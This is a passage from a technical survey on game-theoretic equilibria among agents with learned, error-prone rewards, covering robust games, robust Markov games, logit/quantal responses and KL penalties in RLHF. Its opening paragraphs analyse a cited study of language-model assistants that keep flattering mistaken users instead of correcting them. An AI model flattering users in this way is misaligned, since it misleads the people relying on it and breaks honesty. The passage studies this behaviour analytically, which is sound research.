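Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to language models that flatter their users. An assistant can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The assistant's model has only one parameter, θ, and predicts approval with probability θ for agreement and 1 − θ for honesty. It can't represent users who like both. If the assistant agrees a share s of the time, the best-fitting value is

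θ = s·p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H).

Suppose agreeing wins approval with probability p_S = 0.6 and honesty with probability p_H = 0.8, so honesty is better. An assistant that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest learns θ = 0.2, concludes that agreeing would win approval only 20% of the time, and stays honest. Both behaviors are stable. If p_S = 0.2 and p_H = 0.4, neither behavior is stable, and the assistant can alternate between them. With this model, honesty is the only stable outcome if p_H > 0.5 > p_S. With a correct model, it would be the only stable outcome whenever p_H > p_S.

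Xu and colleagues report that behavioral experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions. The result depends heavily on the restriction to one parameter, because a reward model that scored the two responses separately would learn that honesty is better once it had data on both. Their main model also has only one agent in an unchanging environment.

Other agents can make the loop less stable. In the disinfectant market, the price is 24 minus total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. Suppose each company's agent wrongly believes that an extra unit of its own output lowers the price by 0.5 instead of 1. Every month, the agent adjusts the rest of its model to match the latest price, then chooses the output that looks most profitable. If a single company starts at 6, the most profitable output, it moves to 9, then 7.5, then 8.25, and eventually settles at 8, where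 it earns 32 instead of 36.

Two companies each start at the correct output of 4, then move to 6, 3, 7.5 and 0.75. Eventually they alternate between producing nothing and producing 12 each. When both produce 12, the price falls to 0 and each company loses 144. If they fit their models to all past months instead of just the latest one, they settle at 4.8 each. Both models then predict the price exactly, but each company earns 11.52 instead of 16.

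## Planning for the worst case within the error bound

In most of the examples so far, agents treated their learned rewards as exact. An agent that knows how wrong its reward model could be might instead use robust optimization, a standard method that chooses the strategy with the best worst case. In games, this doesn't change the agents' choices if every payoff can be independently wrong by up to the same amount. With other kinds of uncertainty, it can remove either a bad equilibrium or a good one.

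### Robust games

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas brought robust optimization into game theory in 2006. In a robust game, the agents don't know the payoffs, but they know an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every payoff table they consider possible. They don't need to know how likely each table is. Agent i judges a strategy combination s by its worst-case payoff,

vᵢ(s) = min over u in U of uᵢ(s).

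In a robust equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case payoff by changing only its own strategy. If agents choose actions at random, uᵢ(s) is an expected payoff, and the worst-case payoff table can depend on an agent's probabilities but not on the action it draws.

Every finite game with a bounded uncertainty set has a robust equilibrium. The proof is similar to Nash's, which mainly requires that a mixture of two equally good strategies be at least as good as either one. This holds for robust games because an agent's expected payoff under any single payoff table is linear in its own probabilities, and the worst case is a minimum of such linear functions. Aghassi and Bertsimas also showed how to compute robust equilibria by solving a system of polynomial equations and inequalities when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set.

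A robust equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the learned game. Let w be the most by which any agent's worst-case payoff can fall below its learned one. If agent i switches alone and the combination becomes s′, then

ûᵢ(s′) ≤ vᵢ(s′) + w ≤ vᵢ(s) + w ≤ ûᵢ(s) + w,

so no agent could gain more than w under the learned payoffs. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2017), in *Robust games*, see this link as a reason why rational agents might settle for an approximate equilibrium. An agent that seems to be passing up a small gain may be guarding against an error.

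### Equal errors change nothing

Suppose that each learned payoff may be off by up to ε, independently of the others. The worst case for an agent is then always that all its payoffs are ε too high, so

vᵢ(s) = ûᵢ(s) − ε.

This also holds for random strategies, because the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every payoff leaves every comparison unchanged, so the robust equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the learned game.

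Planning for the worst case does not help the two clinics that stopped screening patients. Their learned payoffs were off by 0.51. When the other clinic screens, the learned payoff is 9.49 for screening and 9.51 for skipping the test. Subtracting 0.51 from each gives worst-case payoffs of 8.98 and 9.00. Skipping still looks better by 0.02, so both agents skip the test, even though they know how large the errors can be. Each clinic then gets −10 instead of 10.

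In a Markov game with discounting, an error of up to ε at every step lowers the worst-case value of every policy by ε/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies again stays the same. The ranking can change if the agents can end the game and no errors occur afterwards. Each extra step then lowers the worst-case value by up to another ε, so agents that plan for the worst case have a reason to end the game early.

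### A stag hunt with one uncertain payoff

Worst-case planning can change what agents do if some payoffs are more uncertain than others. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the hunters have caught many hares but few stags, so they know every payoff except the 4, which may be off by up to w. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth at least p(4 − w), while a hare is always worth 2. A cautious hunter therefore hunts stag only if

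p ≥ 2/(4 − w).

The required probability is 1/2 when w = 0, 2/3 when w = 1 and 1 when w = 2. Once w exceeds 2, no probability is high enough, so both hunting stag is no longer an equilibrium, though both hunting hare still is. If a shared stag really is worth 4, this caution reduces each hunter's payoff from 4 to 2.

With w = 0, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because each requires a probability of 1/2 that the other agent will choose the same action. Any uncertainty about the stag, however small, makes hunting hare risk-dominant, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that remains when agents are slightly unsure of each other's rewards.

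Uneven uncertainty can also restore a good outcome. Suppose the clinics have less data on skipped tests, so their developers allow an error of 0.6 in those scores and 0.51 in the others. When the other clinic screens, the worst case is now 8.98 for screening and 8.91 for skipping, an advantage of 0.07 for screening. The advantage is the same when the other clinic skips. So both agents screen, and each clinic gets 10.

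In both examples, worst-case planning favors the familiar option. This helps the clinics when the familiar option is good, as screening is. But clinics that have always bought their supplies alone know little about what a joint order is worth. If the estimated payoff of 10 for a joint order could be more than 1 too high, cautious agents would never pool their orders, because either could get 9 by buying alone while the other waits.

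### Safe payoffs, lasting equilibria and small regrets

Papers in this literature use "robust" for several aims. Suppose w = 2.5, so that a shared stag is worth between 1.5 and 6.5 to each hunter.

Hunters who want a safe payoff, as in Aghassi and Bertsimas's model, hunt hare, because 1.5 is less than 2.

Another aim is to find a combination that remains an equilibrium whichever payoffs are true, as the error-proof equilibria described earlier do. Both hunting hare is such a combination, but both hunting stag is not, because either hunter would rather switch to hare if the stag is worth only 1.5.

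Agents can also try to minimize their worst-case regret, where regret is how much more an agent could have got with its best response under the true payoffs. If the other hunter chooses stag, regret could be as high as 4.5 for hunting hare but only 0.5 for hunting stag. When both hunters minimize worst-case regret, in one equilibrium each hunts stag 80% of the time. If a shared stag is worth 4, each then averages 2.96.

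A combination that is always an equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium in the safe-payoff sense. Under every possible payoff table, agent i gets at least as much by keeping its strategy as by switching, so its worst case is at least as good. A robust equilibrium is not necessarily always an equilibrium. In the screening game with equal errors, both agents skipping the test is a robust equilibrium, but no combination is an equilibrium under every possible table. Whether a "robust" equilibrium is guaranteed to exist therefore depends on the definition used. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses "robust Nash equilibrium" for a combination that is always an equilibrium, and such a combination may not exist. Most work on robust Markov games uses the term for equilibria of worst-case planners, which exist under mild conditions.

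Equal errors do affect agents that minimize regret. The two options in the screening game look almost equally good, and choosing between them at random roughly halves the largest possible regret. Each agent would skip the test about 51% of the time instead of always, and each clinic would average about −0.2 instead of −10.

Regret also suits rewards learned from comparisons, which determine scores only up to an added constant. Suppose comparisons show that option A's score minus option B's is between −1 and 3. If developers set B's score to 0, A's worst score is −1, so a cautious agent chooses B. If they set A's score to 0, B's worst score is −3, so the agent chooses A. The agent's choice therefore depends on an arbitrary convention, but the largest regret is 1 for A and 3 for B under either one. The cautious method for choosing a joint policy from incomplete data, described in the previous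 section, also uses regret.

### Robust Markov games

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied worst-case planning to agents that learn over many steps. They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator often perform poorly on a real track. They also point out that a self-driving car can't know the other cars' exact rewards.

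In their model, each agent also plays against an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the worst rewards and transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. When only the rewards are uncertain, agent i's value in state s is

Vᵢ(s) = max over πᵢ of min over Rᵢ of E[Rᵢ(s, a) + γVᵢ(s′)],

where a is the agents' joint action and s′ is the next state. Nature can choose differently against each agent, so the agents may be preparing for errors that could never occur together. Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded.

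The definition covers uncertain transitions, but the two learning methods deal only with uncertain rewards. One extends Q-learning and is proven to converge only under restrictive conditions. The other trains an extra set of policies, representing nature, to lower the agents' rewards while the agents learn to raise them. In simulated cooperative and competitive tasks, the trained agents did better than agents that ignored the uncertainty.

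### Robustness as a penalty

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) shows that planning for the worst case is the same as maximizing the learned payoff minus a penalty. The penalty is the most that errors in the uncertainty set could lower the agent's expected payoff. If each payoff can be wrong by up to ε, independently of the others, the penalty is always ε. In a Markov game, the same equivalence holds at each step.

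Other uncertainty sets give penalties that do change behavior. Suppose the squared errors in an agent's payoff table add up to at most α². In a two-agent game, the penalty is then

α‖sᵢ‖‖s₋ᵢ‖,

where ‖sᵢ‖ is the length of agent i's list of probabilities, the square root of the sum of their squares. This is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.71 if it divides its choices evenly between two. Mixing lowers the penalty because a limited total error can't make every action much worse at once.

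In the screening game, each agent has four payoffs that are off by 0.51, so α must be at least 1.02 for the set to include the true payoffs. With α = 1.02, each agent skips the test 51% of the time and each clinic averages −0.2, just as when they minimize regret. Only the description of the possible errors has changed from before, not the learned or true payoffs.

For other reasons, developers already add terms to the training objective, such as a bonus for unpredictability or the Kullback-Leibler penalty used in RLHF. McMahan and colleagues show that these terms also correspond to robust games, but the errors allowed for an action then depend on how often the agents choose it. The result therefore doesn't show that such a term protects agents against a fixed error bound.

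### Why zero-sum games become hard

Linear programming, a standard optimization method, solves ordinary two-player zero-sum games efficiently. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the rewards are uncertain, finding a robust equilibrium of even a one-step zero-sum game is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient method is known.

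We can see why by turning a trivial game into the clinics' bulk-order game. Suppose every learned payoff is 0, which makes the learned game zero-sum, but some payoffs may be too high by the amounts in the table. Each pair lists North first.

| | South: Pool | South: Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Pool** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **North: Alone** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

If North pools while South buys alone, for example, North's worst-case payoff is −6 and South's is −1. Adding 10 to every worst-case payoff gives the payoffs of the bulk-order game, so the robust equilibria are that game's three equilibria, including the one in which both clinics buy alone. In their proof, McMahan and colleagues choose error bounds that reproduce the payoffs of any two-player game in the same way, up to a constant.

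A zero-sum game stops being zero-sum when the players plan for the worst case, because each player plans for different errors. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2025) describes the same problem for uncertain transitions. The game no longer has a single value, because the most one player can guarantee itself generally differs from the least the other player can hold it to.

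When the error bounds apply to each payoff separately, a single player can easily find a safe strategy. It assumes each of its payoffs takes the lowest value within its error bound, then solves the zero-sum game with those payoffs. This strategy guarantees the player a minimum payoff whatever the other player does. Finding an equilibrium between two players who are both this cautious is harder.

McMahan and colleagues also identify uncertainty sets that avoid the problem. If an agent's penalty is the sum of one part that depends only on its own strategy and another that depends only on its opponent's, the second part can't affect its choice. The game is then effectively zero-sum again, and can be solved efficiently for suitable penalties. Another way to avoid the problem is to use risk-sensitive quantal response equilibria, in which agents choose with some randomness.

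### How much data robust equilibria take

Much of the later work assumes that the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are uncertain. The learner usually estimates these probabilities from simulator samples, then looks for an equilibrium that is robust across a set of probabilities around the simulator's true ones. The main difficulty is the number of joint actions.

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives a method whose sample requirement grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions. It also proves that any method's sample requirement must grow with the largest number of actions any agent has. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) reduces the product to a sum, but only for coarse correlated equilibria and for Nash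 equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. The last column gives these factors for ten agents with five actions each.

| Result | Factor from the agents' actions | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, method | Product | 9,765,625 |
| Jiao and Li, method | Sum | 50 |
| Shi and colleagues, lower bound | Largest | 5 |

An earlier method also reached the sum, but its requirement grew with 1/g⁴ instead of 1/g², where g is the largest gain from deviating that the learner will accept.

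Jiao and Li use an especially simple kind of uncertainty, in which nature can choose any next state with probability R. It always picks the worst state, whatever the agents have just done, so the threat doesn't affect how their options compare. It only shrinks the agents' influence on the future by a factor of 1 − R at each step. Jiao and Li's equations imply that a robust equilibrium for R = 0.1 is an ordinary equilibrium of agents that discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Here too, an apparently general form of caution has a much more limited effect, which also helps explain why zero-sum games stay manageable under this kind of uncertainty.

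Learning is harder without a simulator. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only by playing. In some games where the worst-case transitions lead to states that never occur in training, no method ever learns a robust equilibrium. Even without this problem, the total shortfall over K rounds can be on the order of √(K × number of joint actions). For ten agents with five actions each, reducing the average shortfall to 0.1 could then take about a billion rounds.

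Other recent papers extend the theory to new settings:

- Roch and Wang study agents that maximize their long-run average reward. They give a two-player game with no robust equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, and prove that one exists if every state remains reachable from every other.
- Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, add limits on costs, such as safety or resource limits. Finding an exact equilibrium is intractable in their setting, so they solve a relaxed version.
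- *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) and *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) address games too large for a table of every state.

All of these papers, including those of Shi, Jiao and Farhat, analyze only uncertain transitions. Zhang and colleagues' methods handle uncertain rewards, and McMahan and colleagues analyze both. The sample counts don't apply directly to reward models, because a simulator can show which state came next but not how much people value an outcome.

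### Choosing the best equilibrium that might be real

In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) look for strategies that remain an approximate equilibrium under every transition model that fits the data. They study two-player games with known rewards, where a central learner controls both players while collecting data. Their method either returns an approximate equilibrium or certifies that the true game has no exact equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state. Some games that can go on forever have no such equilibrium.

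They measure how close a combination is to equilibrium by its *Nash margin*, the smallest difference between what an agent gets and what it would get from any alternative strategy. The alternatives include the agent's current strategy, so the Nash margin is never positive, unlike the margin of a strict equilibrium. It is 0 at an equilibrium, and elsewhere it is the negative of the most any agent could gain by switching strategies.

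Let Δ be the most that any strategy's value can differ between the estimated model and a candidate model, meaning any model that fits the data. A strategy's value then differs by at most 2Δ between the true model and any candidate, because both are within Δ of the estimate. A gain from deviating is the difference between two values, so it differs by at most 4Δ. An exact equilibrium of the true game is therefore a 4Δ-equilibrium under every candidate. Once the learner has enough data to make 4Δ at most g, it searches for a combination of strategies that is a g-equilibrium under every candidate. If it finds none, the true game has no exact equilibrium.

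The method was tested on six small games. For one game with no equilibrium, it correctly reported that none existed in all ten runs. For another game without an exact equilibrium, it returned an approximate one, which the guarantee allows. Even these games required a lot of data: one took 43 million simulated runs, or 730 million when the learner explored at random.

If several combinations pass the test, the method chooses the one with the highest worst-case welfare. When the true game has an exact equilibrium, the chosen combination's welfare is close to that of the best one. The same idea works for learned rewards. Let s* be the true equilibrium with the highest average payoff w. By the containment result, s* is a 2ε-equilibrium of the learned game. Suppose a coordinator chooses ŝ, the 2ε-equilibrium with the highest average learned payoff ŵ. Then:

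w(ŝ) ≥ ŵ(ŝ) − ε, because the error at ŝ is at most ε;

ŵ(ŝ) ≥ ŵ(s*), because the coordinator chose ŝ;

ŵ(s*) ≥ w(s*) − ε, because the error at s* is at most ε.

The average payoff is therefore at most 2ε below that of the best true equilibrium, however much harm the agents could do to one another. In the screening game, it is a 0.02-equilibrium under the learned payoffs for both agents to screen, which is within the tolerance of 1.02. This outcome also has the highest learned welfare, so the coordinator would choose it, and each clinic would get 10.

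This guarantee requires agents to follow the coordinator's choice even when deviating would gain them up to 2ε under their own reward models. Agents that each maximize their own learned reward would skip the test to gain the extra 0.02. The coordinator also has to find the best approximate equilibrium, which may take too long in a large game.

### Doubt about what the other agents will do

A robust equilibrium protects each agent against payoff errors only if the other agents play their equilibrium strategies. A hunter who counts on a payoff of at least 3 from a shared stag gets nothing if the other hunter chases a hare.

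*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti et al., 2025) proposes a way to protect agents against this kind of surprise. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent plans for the worst behavior within a chosen distance of the others' equilibrium strategies. This is a Nash equilibrium when the distance is 0, and when the distance is large enough, each agent plays the strategy that is safest against anything the others might do. Strategically robust equilibria exist under the same assumptions as Nash equilibria and are no harder to compute.

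The two kinds of caution together can remove an equilibrium that would survive either one alone. Suppose a shared stag may be worth 1 less than it seems, and each hunter allows for a 40% chance that the other hunts hare. Allowing only for the reward error lowers the value of hunting stag from 4 to 3, and allowing only for the other hunter's choice lowers it to 2.4. Both values are still above the 2 from a hare. Allowing for both lowers it to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so both hunters choose hare.

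Lanzetti and colleagues found that agents often get higher payoffs when they are robust to others' behavior, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". In the disinfectant market, for example, if each company prepares for its rival to produce 0.6 more than expected, the outcome is the same as when both reward models overstate the unit cost by 0.6. Without any agreement, both companies produce less, closer to what a monopoly would produce, and earn more at the buyers' expense.

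People who set the rules for other agents can also plan for the worst case. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Eric Zhao and colleagues train a policy for a rule-setter, such as a government that sets taxes, and judge it by the worst equilibrium the other agents might reach in response. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but they show that simple learning agents can find it efficiently in smooth games, the class for which Roughgarden's welfare bound holds. In a simulated economy, a tax policy trained this way raised welfare by 15%, even when the taxpayers were imperfect learners that weren't included in its training.

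In the bulk-order game, such a rule-setter could promise compensation of 2.7 to any clinic that waits for a joint order while the other buys alone. That clinic would then get 6.7 instead of 4, more than the 6 it would get by also buying alone. Pooling becomes better by at least 0.7 whatever the other clinic does, so reward errors of up to 0.3 can't reverse the choice. The promise raises welfare in the worst equilibrium from 12 to 20 and leaves it at 20 in the best. If both agents pool, the rule-setter pays nothing.

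## Equilibria of agents that choose with some randomness

An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action can switch actions because of a tiny error in the scores. If it instead chooses with some randomness, favoring higher-scoring actions, the same error changes its action probabilities only slightly. Whether the equilibrium among several such agents also changes only slightly depends on how much randomness they use.

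### Logit responses

The most common rule of this kind is the logit response. If action a has an expected payoff of u(a), given what the other agents do, the agent chooses it with probability

P(a) = e^(u(a)/T) / Σ e^(u(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all of its actions b. The temperature T sets the amount of randomness. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.02. The agent chooses it 50.5% of the time if T = 1, 55% if T = 0.1, and practically always if T = 0.001. An error that makes the other action look better by 0.02 moves the first agent's choice by one percentage point and reverses the last agent's choice completely.

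In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent responds to the others in this way or by a similar smooth rule. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe how people play games. An agent follows the logit rule exactly if it maximizes its expected payoff plus T times the entropy of its choices, the bonus for unpredictability mentioned earlier. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) explains that an agent also follows the rule if it adds independent Gumbel noise to each payoff and then picks the action with the highest total.

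The entropy of a choice among k actions lies between 0 and ln k, so a logit agent's expected payoff is within T ln k of the best it could get. A quantal response equilibrium of the learned game is therefore a (T ln k + 2ε)-equilibrium of the true game.

### Two suppliers again

In the earlier game with two suppliers, each clinic gets 1 if both choose A, α if both choose B, and 0 otherwise, so the best Nash equilibrium jumps from A to B as α passes 1. With logit responses, both agents choose A with the same probability p in equilibrium, and

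p = σ((p − α(1 − p))/T).

When α = 1, p = 1/2 always solves this equation. Near that point, a change in one agent's probability changes the other's response by 1/(2T) times as much. If T is above 0.5, this factor is below 1 and p = 1/2 is the only equilibrium. If T is below 0.5, there are two more equilibria.

| Temperature | Probability of choosing A | Each clinic's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
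| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 24%, 50% or 76% | 0.64, 0.50 or 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 14%, 50% or 86% | 0.75, 0.50 or 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2%, 50% or 98% | 0.96, 0.50 or 0.96 |

Suppose T = 1 and α is 1.02 in both reward models instead of 1. The probability of choosing A falls from 0.5 to about 0.495, so the error no longer causes a jump. But the agents now choose the same supplier only half the time, and each clinic gets about 0.5 instead of 1.

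Any other formula that treats the two suppliers alike and guarantees a unique equilibrium would also make the clinics fail to coordinate half the time when α = 1. In that case, swapping the suppliers' names leaves the game unchanged, so swapping them in any equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, the swap must leave it unchanged, so both agents choose each supplier half the time.

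At low temperatures the clinics can coordinate, but a small change in the agents' reward estimates can again make their behavior jump. Suppose T = 0.45 and the agents have settled on choosing A 76% of the time. If their estimate of α rises gradually from 1 to 1.07, that equilibrium disappears at about 1.065, and the probability of choosing A drops to 17%.

### How far an error can move the equilibrium

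When there is enough randomness, a short proof limits the effect of errors in any game. Let F(s) list the agents' logit responses to a strategy combination s under the true payoffs, and let F̂(s) list them under the learned payoffs. Measure the distance between two combinations by the largest change, for any agent, in the probability of any set of its actions. Suppose that F is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks every distance by at least a factor q < 1. If s* is the true equilibrium and ŝ a learned one, then:

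‖ŝ − s*‖ ≤ ‖F̂(ŝ) − F(ŝ)‖ + ‖F(ŝ) − F(s*)‖, by the triangle inequality;

‖F̂(ŝ) − F(ŝ)‖ ≤ ε/(2T), because payoff errors of at most ε can't move a logit response further;

‖F(ŝ) − F(s*)‖ ≤ q‖ŝ − s*‖, because F is a contraction.

Put together,

‖ŝ − s*‖ ≤ ε/(2T(1 − q)).

The factor 1/(1 − q) is the multiplier that appeared when agents chose quantities. With two agents, q is at most R/(4T), where R is the most that one agent's choice can change the difference between two of the other's payoffs. If T is above R/4, the bound becomes

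‖ŝ − s*‖ ≤ 2ε/(4T − R).

In the supplier game with α = 1, R is 2. For T = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.02, four times the shift in the example. The example's shift was smaller because only one payoff was wrong, and an agent that chooses B receives that payoff only half the time. If both reward models scored A 0.02 too high and B 0.02 too low, whatever the other clinic did, the probability would move by almost exactly 0.02.

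*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves a related condition that also covers games with many actions and several groups of agents. An older argument relied on an overestimate of how sensitive logit responses are, so it guaranteed a unique equilibrium in the supplier game only for T above 1. Wang's condition guarantees one for T above 0.5, which is the true threshold. It also guarantees that agents who repeatedly respond to each other reach the equilibrium from any starting point. But Wang warns that with too much entropy, a policy is stable only because it is too random to follow rewards closely.

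With more than two agents, R is the sum of the effects of all the other agents, so the temperature needed for this guarantee can rise with the number of agents. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) found that in simulations of large games, Q-learning, a standard learning method, always settled at a single point once agents explored enough.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that a class of zero-sum games has a unique logit equilibrium at every positive temperature T, so these games don't need a minimum temperature. The proof takes two equilibria and shows that T times the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between them, in both directions, equals a sum of payoffs that cancels to zero, so the two must be identical. Adding reward errors to the same calculation shows that, in a two-player zero-sum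 game, the players' shifts add up to at most ε/T, which is 0.2 when T = 0.1 and the error ε is 0.02.

### Raising and lowering the temperature

Developers often start training with a lot of randomness so that agents try many actions, then reduce it. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version of Q-learning that converges to quantal response equilibria. As the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, changes, equilibria can merge or vanish, so the outcome depends on past temperatures as well as the final one.

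The clinics' bulk-order game has an equilibrium in which both agents usually pool, but only if T is below about 0.32. If developers raise T above this level for long enough, the agents switch to buying alone, and they don't switch back when developers lower T toward 0. Welfare falls from nearly 20 to 12.

Temporarily increasing randomness can also help. Suppose two clinics both use a supplier worth 0.5 when they could both use one worth 1. Raising T above about 0.16 and then lowering it moves them to the better supplier. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that raising and then lowering T can multiply or divide the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

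A unique equilibrium can be a bad one. At T = 0.4, in the only equilibrium of the bulk-order game, each clinic buys alone more than 99% of the time.

### Adding caution about other agents

Gonzales and colleagues combine randomness with caution in what they call a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) introduced this kind of equilibrium. Each agent judges its strategy as if an imaginary adversary could change the other agents' behavior, but had to pay a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If the penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a strategy with an uncertain payoff u is worth

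−(1/c) ln E[e^(−cu)],

where c measures caution. This is close to the average payoff when c is near 0 and approaches the worst payoff as c grows. In the stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 2, hunting stag is then better only if the other hunter chooses stag with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−2c)). That is 50% for c near 0, 73% for c = 0.5 and 88% for c = 1.

The strategically robust equilibria of Lanzetti and colleagues instead set a hard limit on how far the others' behavior may shift. Gonzales and colleagues show that this is a special case of their own definition, in which the adversary's penalty is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. Their definition also includes kinds of caution that no hard limit can reproduce. Under a hard limit, doubling every payoff doubles a strategy's worst-case value, which isn't true of the formula above. However, their stability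 result assumes that the penalty changes gradually, so it doesn't cover hard limits.

### When caution makes the equilibrium stable

Gonzales and colleagues prove a stability theorem: the agents' strategies change by at most a constant times the largest change in any payoff. The randomness bonus and the caution penalty both make each agent's objective more strongly curved, which makes the constant smaller. The theorem assumes that this curvature makes the equilibrium unique.

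That assumption is too strong. Curvature gives each agent a unique best response to the others, but the game can still have several equilibria. In the supplier game at T = 0.45, the entropy bonus makes both agents' objectives strongly curved, yet there are three equilibria. This also contradicts the paper's statement that every finite game has a unique quantal response equilibrium at any level of randomness.

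*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives a sufficient condition by treating the two agents and their two imaginary adversaries as a four-player game. If that game is strongly monotone, the equilibrium is unique and moves at most in proportion to the payoff error. The proof is nearly the same as for agents that choose quantities.

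Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, show that agents can meet this condition whatever the payoffs are. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty and a particular randomness bonus (a log barrier, not entropy) of strength T, it is enough that

16·T₁·T₂·c₁·c₂ > 1.

If the agents are alike, T·c must exceed 1/4. Developers can therefore use less randomness if they add more caution, and they don't need to know the game. But T = 0.1 requires c above 2.5, and a hunter that cautious prefers stag to hare only if it is at least 99.3% sure that its partner will also hunt stag.

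Milder caution than the theory requires may be enough in practice. Zhang and Mazumdar trained pairs of agents in a simulated grid where they could cooperate or defect. Ten runs with caution converged quickly and consistently, while ten without it varied widely and may never have converged. Some of their experiments with caution didn't meet the theoretical condition.

### Hunting stags and making soup

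Gonzales and colleagues built these equilibria into a learning algorithm for games with many steps. In each episode, it works backward from the last step:

1. It estimates each agent's long-run value for every combination of actions, as a weighted sum of known features, and adds a bonus for combinations that the agents have rarely tried.
2. It treats these estimates as a payoff table and computes an approximate risk-sensitive equilibrium.
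3. It uses the equilibrium's value to estimate the values one step earlier.

The agents then play the computed strategies, and the results become data for the next episode. Over K episodes, the average amount any agent could gain by deviating, measured by its own cautious objective, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor set by approximation errors. More randomness widens the range of possible values, which weakens this guarantee.

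The researchers compared several levels of caution with two alternatives, logit agents without caution and agents that computed Nash equilibria. (Higher values of the paper's risk parameter seem to mean more caution in the theory but less in the experiments, so the agents' behavior is a better guide to the results.)

In the first test, two agents moved around a 9×9 grid, where they could pick up hares near their starting points or stags in the corners. When they met, they received the payoffs of the stag hunt. The agents hunted stag under some settings, with team returns near 60, and hare under others, with returns near 20. The logit and Nash agents also learned to hunt stag, but their returns fell between those two levels.

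The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, some of the time. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. Comparing the share of return lost can make hunting hare look better than it is, because a stag-hunting pair that lost half of a return of 60 would still earn more than a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

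The second test used Overcooked, where the Nash agents had already done worse in training. When a partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the Nash agents, the logit agents and agents at some other settings kept less than 40%. With unfamiliar partners trained by the Nash method, cautious agents earned at least as much as the partner in nearly every pairing, and two to three times as much at the best settings. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so the difference probably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot, and the cautious agents' higher earnings don't necessarily mean that the team delivered more soup.

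Logit agents without caution did about as well with unfamiliar partners as the Nash agents, so caution seems to matter more than randomness. These tests changed the partners' behavior but not the rewards, so they don't directly test the stability theorem. The paper reports five training runs in one place and a single run in another, which makes it hard to judge how much the results would vary.

### The penalty in language model training

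In RLHF with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength λ, the best policy is a logit response with temperature T = λ, weighted by the starting model. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) also connects logit choice to Kullback-Leibler penalties. A reward error of at most ε changes the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of e^(2ε/λ). With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, that factor is 1.22.

If two language models train against each other, each with its own penalty, the contraction bound holds with λ in place of T. For rewards between 0 and 1, R can be as large as 2, so the bound may require λ to be above 0.5. At λ = 0.5, training can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. The RLHF run mentioned earlier raised probabilities by an average factor of more than e²⁵. For optimization that strong, the bound gives no guarantee unless the models affect each other's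 rewards very little. Nash learning from human feedback is an exception because its game is zero-sum.

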